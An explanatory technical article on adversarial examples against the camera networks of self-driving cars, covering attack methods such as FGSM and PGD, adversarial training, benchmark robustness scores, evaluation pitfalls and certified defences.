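# The safety risk of adversarial examples for self-driving cars, and how to evaluate networks before deployment

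## What adversarial examples are and how a self-driving car uses its cameras

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights, which its developers fit to example data instead of writing rules by hand. Such networks recognise objects in photographs about as well as people do, yet an alteration too small for a person to notice can change their output. Self-driving cars rely on these networks to find pedestrians, lane markings and traffic signs. Researchers have made a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few stickers on it.

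A network's misreading of a sign may not cause a crash, because whether the car brakes also depends on other sensors, later images of the same sign, planning software and, in most cars on the road, a human driver. The danger depends on how easily an attacker can cause a misreading and how the rest of the vehicle responds to it.

The term "adversarial example" dates from December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported finding a nearly invisible change that caused an error for every image tried. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to compute such changes and an explanation of why they exist. Attacks on simpler learning programs are older. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute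 of Standards and Technology, traces them back to 1988 and mentions work from 2004 on getting spam past filters.

### The formal definition

Let x be the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and y its correct label. Let f be a classifier, a network that gives one label to a whole image. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is a list of changes to the pixels, and obtains x' = x + δ. The result is an adversarial example if

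f(x') ≠ y, while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows the attacker to make. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns the list of changes into one number. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe the permitted images as a ball of radius ε around the original. A careful test also checks that the network classifies the unaltered image correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who will settle for any wrong label needs no change for the other 20% of images.

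The condition above describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and needs f(x') = t. The choice of label matters on the road because a car will probably slow down if it mistakes a stop sign for a give-way sign, but may not if it mistakes it for a speed limit sign. Targeted attacks are harder, and anyone who can mount them can also mount an untargeted attack by trying every wrong label and keeping the one that needs the smallest change.

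Most research uses one of three norms. Suppose a grey image has three by three pixels, all with the value 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One attacker raises the centre pixel to 0.9. Another raises all nine to 0.5.

| Norm | What it measures | One pixel raised by 0.6 | Nine pixels raised by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 1 | 9 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
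| L∞ | Largest change to any single pixel | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The two changes are equally large by the L2 norm, but a person would see a bright dot in one picture and a slightly paler square in the other. An L∞ budget of 0.25 permits the square but not the dot, while an L0 budget of one pixel permits the dot but not the square. A claim that a network withstands perturbations "up to ε" is therefore meaningless without the norm and the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three norms closely tracks human vision. A sticker on a sign changes a limited patch of pixels by a large amount, so a good result against a small L∞ budget is little evidence that a network can withstand stickers.

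A digital photograph usually stores each pixel value in 8 bits, so the smallest possible change to a pixel value is 1/255, or about 0.004 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the sensor's precision. In their best-known demonstration, a change of ε = 0.007 altered the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, gave to a photograph. After the network rescales its input, 0.007 equals the smallest step the image file can store. They allowed a change of 0.25 for handwritten digits because those images are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after the change.

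### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. Few real attackers know this much, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst-case opponent. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which are either a confidence score for each label or just the final label. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

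A car maker does not publish its network's weights, but an attacker can buy the car, hold signs up to it and watch which speed limit appears on the dashboard. The attacker may not even need to test the car this way, because an adversarial example built on one network often works against another, a property called transfer. The attacker can train a substitute network for the same task, mount a white-box attack on it and show the resulting example to the car.

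Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow measured how often adversarial examples made for one model fool another (*Transferability in Machine Learning*, 2016). They trained five neural networks on five separate batches of handwritten digits, and at least 49% of the adversarial examples built on any one network also fooled each of the others. The rates varied widely between different kinds of learning program. A neural network misread between 0.82% and 38.27% of the altered digits, depending on the kind of program they were made to fool. The team also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to each to train a substitute, and caused error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively. The digits measured 28 by 28 pixels and the perturbations were large, so these experiments show that transfer happens, but not how often it would happen to the network in a car.

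### Noise, bad weather and poisoned training data

Random noise is much less effective than an adversarial perturbation at causing errors. Szegedy and colleagues made one small digit-recognition network misclassify every training image with perturbations averaging only 0.058 of the pixel range. Random noise almost twice as strong, at 0.1, caused no errors. When the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

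Goodfellow and colleagues explain the gap with simple arithmetic. A basic unit of a network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel with a negative weight by ε, so that every change increases the sum. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the sum moves by ε × m × n. If there are 10,000 pixels, all the weights have size 0.1, and ε is 0.01, the sum moves by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.1, a hundred times less. A network can therefore pass a thorough test with random noise but fail immediately against an attacker.

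Rain, fog and low sun also degrade images, and a car encounters them far more often than it encounters an attacker. Because weather isn't designed to exploit a network's weights, engineers can estimate from road data how often it causes errors. They can also restrict a vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is supposed to work. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (Qayyum, Usama and colleagues, 2019) notes that SAE, the engineering society that defines the term, recommends that a vehicle monitor while driving whether it is still inside that domain. These measures do little against an attacker, who can put up an altered sign on a clear day on a road where the car is meant to operate.

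In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, which leaves a fault in the trained network's weights. An adversarial example changes only the network's input after deployment, not the network itself. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern to the training images and later shows the same pattern to the deployed network. A sticker that triggers a backdoor might look like an adversarial sticker, but it works only if someone has already altered the training data.

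### From the camera to the brakes

Most accounts of automated driving divide the software into perception, planning and control. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the sensors used for perception: cameras, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar, ultrasonic sensors, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Cameras capture the colour and lettering needed to read signs and traffic lights, while LiDAR and radar mainly measure distance, shape and speed. Sensor fusion combines these data into one estimate of the surroundings.

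Suppose the car approaches a stop sign. The camera records a frame, and a network called an object detector draws a box around each object it finds, including the sign, and labels it. Some systems then pass the contents of the sign's box to a separate classifier that identifies the type of sign. Other networks use the same frame to find the lane and estimate depth.

Tracking software then links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that the car records one stop sign instead of fifty unrelated detections. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car moves less than half a metre between frames, so it photographs the sign many times as it approaches. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they accept an object, and they keep it through a few missed frames. A misreading in one frame may therefore have no effect, and an attacker needs to cause errors in several frames in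 a row, as the distance and angle change. However, once the tracker accepts a false object, it can keep that object for a few frames after the false detections stop.

The car then predicts how other road users will move and plans its own response. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) splits planning into choosing a route, choosing a behaviour (here, stopping at the line) and computing a safe, comfortable path. Map data may help at this stage, for example where a stored speed limit contradicts the one from the camera. Control, the last stage, turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. It cannot check whether perception was right, so it will carry out a plan even if the plan is based on a perception error.

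Some newer systems replace separate perception and planning modules with a single end-to-end network that turns sensor data into a driving path. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that this blurs the boundaries between modules and allows attacks that cut across them. Engineers may also have no explicit "stop sign" label to compare with the map.

Research has not covered these stages evenly. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on the AI in automated vehicles, found that more than 86% of the studies targeted perception, most often the camera, and that none had yet attacked prediction or planning. Three years later, Yan and Yin included trajectory prediction among the tasks at risk. Much of the evidence is about a single network's output (the component level), but judging safety requires knowing what the whole vehicle does (the system level).

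### Who can catch the error

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system assists with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. Through Level 2, the driver remains fully responsible, according to the US road-safety agency NHTSA. At Level 3 the system drives, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its operational design domain, and a Level 5 system does so everywhere. Consumers cannot yet buy a car that lets them stop paying attention, according to NHTSA, so the driverless vehicles now on public roads belong to fleets such as robotaxi services.

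The level of automation determines what can prevent a collision after the network misreads a sign. At Level 2, an attentive driver can brake, because the attacker designed the altered stop sign to still look like a stop sign to a person. This check is valuable because human eyes do not share the network's weakness, but it is unreliable. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* explains that a feature is Level 2 if the manufacturer states that a human supervisor is responsible for safety, however capable the feature may be. Some Level 2 cars turn at junctions and stop at red lights, and a driver who has watched the car stop correctly a hundred times has little reason to expect that it will ignore the next sign. In a driverless car, other sensors, the map or the planning software must correct the error, usually within a few seconds.

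### Three questions for every sector

Banks and hospitals also use image networks, and the mathematics of the attack is the same there. The danger differs because it depends on who can alter the input, what they gain, and what would catch the error before it does harm.

Anyone who can reach the roadside can alter what a car's camera records, but a vandal or saboteur rarely makes money from it. Later frames, other sensors, the map or an attentive driver may catch the error, but they have to do so before the car reaches the junction.

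In banking, a person trying to deceive the system often supplies its input, such as a photograph of a face or an identity document, and can make money directly from a single success. A second identity check or a limit on transfers can stop the fraud, and the bank can sometimes recover the money afterwards.

A medical scan normally stays inside the hospital's systems, so the most likely attacker is an insider or an intruder on the network, who might profit from false insurance claims. A doctor who examines the scan independently can catch the software's error before treatment begins, unless the hospital lets the software decide which scans doctors see.

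## Attacks on single networks with digital images

The simplest way to attack a network is to add the perturbation to an image file and give the file directly to the network. Because no printer, camera or moving car is involved, the researcher controls every pixel exactly and can repeat the attack on thousands of images. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, neither of which is a driving data set. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, cars and lorries. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

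### The fast gradient sign method

During training, a loss function L measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and the developers adjust the weights to reduce this loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The gradient, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Ordinary training software can compute it for all pixels at once.

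If the perturbation δ is small, the loss after the attack is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. An L∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and +ε. The sum is therefore largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε × sign(∇L).

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs only one gradient calculation. In an untargeted attack, the attacker changes every pixel in the direction that increases the loss for the correct label. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the loss for the wrong label t and changes every pixel in the direction that decreases it.

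The approximation is exact for a linear classifier, whose score is simply a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose such a classifier labels a CIFAR-10 image "lorry" if the score is positive and "car" if it is negative. The image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the attack shifts the score by

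3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

After the attack, the score for an image of a lorry drops from 0.5 to −0.46 and the network classifies it as a car, though no pixel value has changed by more than 8 levels out of 255.

A single step often fools deep networks too, even though they are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 87.15% of the CIFAR-10 test set, using ε = 0.1 on rescaled images. The network assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%, so checking for low confidence would not have detected the attack.

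### Projected gradient descent

The fast method assumes that the gradient at the original image still holds at the edge of the budget. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, and a pixel that should first get brighter may later need to get darker. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it on CIFAR-10 with pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2:

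1. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2. The team used 7 rounds in training and 20 in its hardest test.

For example, a pixel with an original value of 100 might start at 105. Two upward steps raise it to 107 and then 109, and the projection reduces 109 to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the value to 106.

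PGD could get stuck at a perturbation that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. This conjecture rests on experiments, and only a mathematical proof can rule out a stronger perturbation that PGD never finds.

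### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who sees only confidence scores can still estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the score changes. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes 3,072 queries per step, so practical methods change many pixels at once. Square Attack, for example, recolours randomly placed squares and keeps a change only if it brings the network closer to an error. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the network already misclassifies and change it gradually towards the original, checking that the label stays wrong.

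Testing a defended network only with transfer attacks, which are built on a substitute network, can make it look much safer than it is. One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a seven-step attack built with its own weights. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attack was built on a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, almost as high as on unaltered images, when it was built on an undefended network of the same design.

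### Why such small changes work

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in small pockets that ordinary data almost never reach. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not explain why a trained classifier would have such pockets.

Goodfellow and colleagues instead blamed the near-linearity of networks. Designers build networks largely from linear or nearly linear units because these are easier to train, but many tiny changes to an image can add up in such networks, as in the lorry example. When the team moved an image gradually along the gradient-sign direction, the scores changed in almost straight lines and the wrong label held over a wide range. The errors therefore fill broad regions, which also helps to explain transfer. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered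 digit, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network agreed only 54.3% of the time with a network of radial basis functions, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern. The radial basis network still misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%.

Near-linearity cannot fully explain adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that it did not account for every error. Mądry and colleagues later found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which a linear model cannot explain.

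A related argument starts from the number of pixels. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for a linear classifier with weights w. To turn the score w·x into its exact opposite, the attacker changes every pixel value by

2 × |w·x| / ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. If weights and pixel values were random numbers centred on zero, most of the terms in the score would cancel, while the magnitudes in ‖w‖₁ would keep adding up. The required change would then shrink with the square root of the number of inputs. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the attacker would need only a seventh of the change per pixel. But training selects weights precisely so that the terms do not cancel on real images. The argument shows why high dimension makes a linear classifier fragile without showing how fragile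 a trained network is.

The third explanation is that networks learn some image features that predict the label well but change easily, such as a faint texture that tends to accompany lorries. A network uses these features because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can alter them without a person noticing. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered images until a network misread them, for example a dog as a cat, and relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these seemingly mislabelled images classified normal photographs far better than chance. The changes to the dog images must therefore have carried real information about cats.

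These accounts are compatible, since one describes how small changes add up and another describes what they act on, but they lead to different expectations about defence. If near-linearity is the main cause, a better design might remove the weakness without reducing accuracy. If networks depend on features that are fragile but predictive, a robust network has to use fewer of them and will be less accurate on ordinary images. The measured loss of accuracy from the standard defence fits the second expectation better, though it does not prove it.

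### Adversarial training and its cost

The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, with θ standing for the weights:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum, over all δ within the budget, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Developers use PGD to approximate the maximum, which is the attacker's task, and ordinary training for the minimum. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

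The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean digits and digits altered by the fast method, which cut the error rate under that method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate above 86%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with a large perturbation budget, a network trained on one-step attacks learns to handle only those perturbations and has no resistance to PGD. Newer one-step methods come closer to the robustness of PGD training but still fall short. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one of them almost matched ten-step PGD training in the easiest CIFAR-100 setting, with 22.68% of attacked images classified correctly against 23.78%. In the hardest setting, its accuracy on attacked images fell to 0.00%, against 4.13%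 for PGD training.

Each PGD step takes roughly as much computation as a normal training step, so seven steps plus the weight update make training take about eight times as much computation. The network also has to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label.

Adversarial training usually also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, or clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks. Compared with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both under an L∞ budget. The designs matched exactly in all of the ImageNet comparisons, but in fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 ones. A car maker would have to weigh such a loss,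 which affects every journey, against protection from attacks that most cars will never face.

Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate in bad weather. *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. A normally trained network classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of image damage, so an average score can hide a serious loss in one condition.

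### The best scores so far

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. On 2 April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. As of 22 May 2026, the best ImageNet network in the leaderboard's downloadable collection had 59.68%. All the budgets below use the L∞ norm.

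| Data set and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normally trained | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Method of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Normally trained (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best entry | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Out of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the best network gets about 6 wrong without any attack, and an attacker can make it misread another 20, leaving about 74 correct. In 2017, the best known result under attack was around 45% correct. This large improvement took much more data as well as better methods. The best network was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

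In the ImageNet rows, the defended network is more accurate than the undefended one even on clean images. However, it also has a larger and more modern design, so this comparison does not show that robustness leaves accuracy intact. The robust accuracies on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable either, because the ImageNet budget is only half as large.

### How measurements mislead

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower the measured figure. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, with the same weights and the same limit on perturbation size.

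A mistake in the test can produce a far larger error in measured accuracy. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.7 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell which of ten classes a grey image came from, so the attack in that test must have missed perturbations that would have lowered the accuracy.

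Gradient masking is a common cause of such failures. A defence masks the gradient when it leaves the adversarial examples in place but gives the attacker no useful direction for finding them. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the computed gradient is zero, the fast method changes nothing, and the network appears immune. An attacker can get round this by computing the gradient without the rounding, then testing the altered image with the rounding restored.

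Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this kind of substitution in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of them completely and one partially. Researchers then began to evaluate their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, but often did so badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

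Designing an adaptive attack takes time and skill, and two teams may design different ones. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed alternative that has become the standard benchmark, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025). It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it can reveal some cases of gradient masking. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

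Croce and colleagues showed the value of combining attacks in a small demonstration with 50 CIFAR-10 images and one defended network. After simple PGD, the network still classified 29 images correctly. One of AutoAttack's PGD versions reduced this to 27, and the other then reduced it to 26.

Even AutoAttack overestimates some defences. RobustBench therefore also publishes the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each network. The corrections are especially revealing for three entries whose developers added a component to a network that was already robust:

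| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the best CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The components produced a gain in every case under AutoAttack, but all of it disappeared under the stronger attacks, so no evidence remains that they helped. The table does not prove that they did harm, because the original networks were not tested with attacks tailored in the same way. Bunzel still uses the outdated score of 75.28% to name the most robust CIFAR-10 network.

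Some defences are much less robust. One had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, which fell to 7.40% after repeated runs of Square Attack. Four other published defences on the leaderboard have robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, although they classify roughly nine in ten unaltered images correctly.

To keep AutoAttack reliable, Croce and colleagues generally accept only networks that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying. An automated vehicle may compress, round or filter its camera images before they reach the network. A developer testing such a system needs to run an adaptive attack as well as AutoAttack, which is best treated as a minimum test.

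The choice of test images also affects the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and three of the four attacks, and its scores are about half a point above the leaderboard's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used 1,000 images, which gives a robust accuracy near 60% a margin of error of about 3 points. RobustBench uses 5,000 images for ImageNet, and its two best networks on that dataset differ by 0.12 points, or six images.

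### From image files to the road

A successful digital attack proves that a network makes a particular error when an image is changed by no more than a stated amount. Attacks on normally trained networks succeed on practically every image. A developer can therefore assume that an ordinary vision network in a car has the same weakness unless tests show otherwise, even though CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain few scenes like those a car encounters.

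Digital tests don't measure how likely such an error is on the road. To alter individual pixels, an attacker would need access to the data between the car's camera and the network, and someone with that much control over the car's computer may have easier ways to cause a crash. Digital tests also give every image its own perturbation, while a person who puts a sticker on a sign has to choose one pattern in advance for all the frames the camera will record.

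A good score on digital attacks is also weak evidence that a car is safe. Stickers change pixels by far more than a budget of 8 levels allows. Robust accuracy counts all errors equally, so mistaking one kind of lorry for another lowers the score as much as overlooking a pedestrian. It also does not measure whether the car would have braked.

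## Mathematical proofs that a network resists attack

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example, and a better search might still succeed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition between verifiers, which are programs that try to prove or refute statements about a network. For one set of 60 problems, the designers hid counterexamples where projected gradient descent (PGD) was unlikely to find them. A simple tool that searches with PGD found none, while the two best tools found 45 and 39. Nobody deliberately hides counterexamples in a car's network, but gradient masking can hide adversarial examples from PGD by accident.

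A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the network's answer for a given image. It covers every attack within that limit, including attacks not yet invented. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with a certificate. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound. If a network has a certified accuracy of 60% and classifies 70% of images correctly under the strongest known attack, its true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%.

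### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to obtain certificates without analysing the inside of the network. The method adds different random noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy, and takes the most common label. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against, so they have little effect on the most common label.

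Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Let pA be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The winning label then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 10% "speed limit". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If the attacker spreads a perturbation of this size evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by 0.64/√3,072 ≈ 0.012, or about 3 levels out of 255. The usual limit of 8 levels per value allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74, which is larger than the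 0.64 certified here.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance ‖δ‖. The proof assumes nothing about the network except that it gives 90% of the original cloud the label A. The most harmful network consistent with that fact has a flat boundary between the two labels, at right angles to the shift. The share of copies labelled A then falls to

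Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the area under the bell curve to the left of z. For a shift of 0.5, this is Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61%, and A still wins. At 0.64 the share reaches 50% and the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can derive a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

Since no one can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, the team estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to choose the label and another 100,000 to find a value that pA exceeds with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

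A developer can do this work before deployment, and the car only has to take the vote. With 100 copies, a vote on an ImageNet picture took 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 metres. The classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on only 1%, but needed a hundred times as much computation. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain more often by pushing the vote towards a tie.

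The network has to learn to recognise very noisy images, which lowers its accuracy on clean ones. Cohen and colleagues measured the following on 500 ImageNet pictures:

| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Even the largest of these radii is tiny compared with the change a sticker makes to an image. Turning one white pixel black changes three colour values by 1 each, an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. Changing ten pixels this way gives about 5.5. Gaussian noise certifies only an L2 ball, so researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

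### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Most verifiers instead work through the network's arithmetic. In bound propagation, the verifier starts with the range each pixel can take within the budget. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range each unit can output. Finally, it calculates the range of the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If that entire range is above zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

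The calculated ranges are often too wide, because simple bound propagation treats units as independent even when they respond to the same pixels. Consider a toy network with one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose the margin is

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

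Each unit can reach 1, so the verifier calculates a minimum of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which proves nothing. But the two units can never reach 1 at the same time.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases. The second unit always outputs 0 when x is between 0 and 1, and the first always outputs 0 when x is between −1 and 0. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, which proves the property.

A large network may need splits on many units, and each split can double the number of cases. The leading tools therefore replace fixed ranges with straight-line bounds, which preserve some information about how units depend on the input. They also process many cases at once on a graphics card. If time runs out before every case is settled, the verifier returns no result, and the property may be true or false.

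### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either with a proof or with a counterexample. Its results on five sets of problems were very uneven:

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
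| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, which barely affects most of the network's units. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but the attacker can change every pixel by 1 level out of 255, and the transformers' arithmetic is harder to bound.

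The traffic-sign networks classify pictures of German signs between 30 and 64 pixels wide. Their designers restricted most of the weights to +1 or −1 so that the networks could run on cheap, low-power hardware. Two of the three networks classify more than 95% of unaltered German signs correctly. The 45 properties to be proved use nine test images and L∞ budgets from 1 to 15, presumably in levels out of 255. No tool proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 36. The networks' description gives no indication that they were adversarially trained, so the result is weak evidence of how well a defended sign classifier would do.

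Four tools settled all 39 problems in another set, built on a detector for Chinese traffic signs. They proved 11 and refuted 28. However, the attacker in those problems controls only two numbers rather than thousands of pixel values. A third set relevant to driving uses a much reduced version of the object detector YOLO, which has to keep at least one sufficiently confident box on an object. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems, but the images were only 52 pixels wide.

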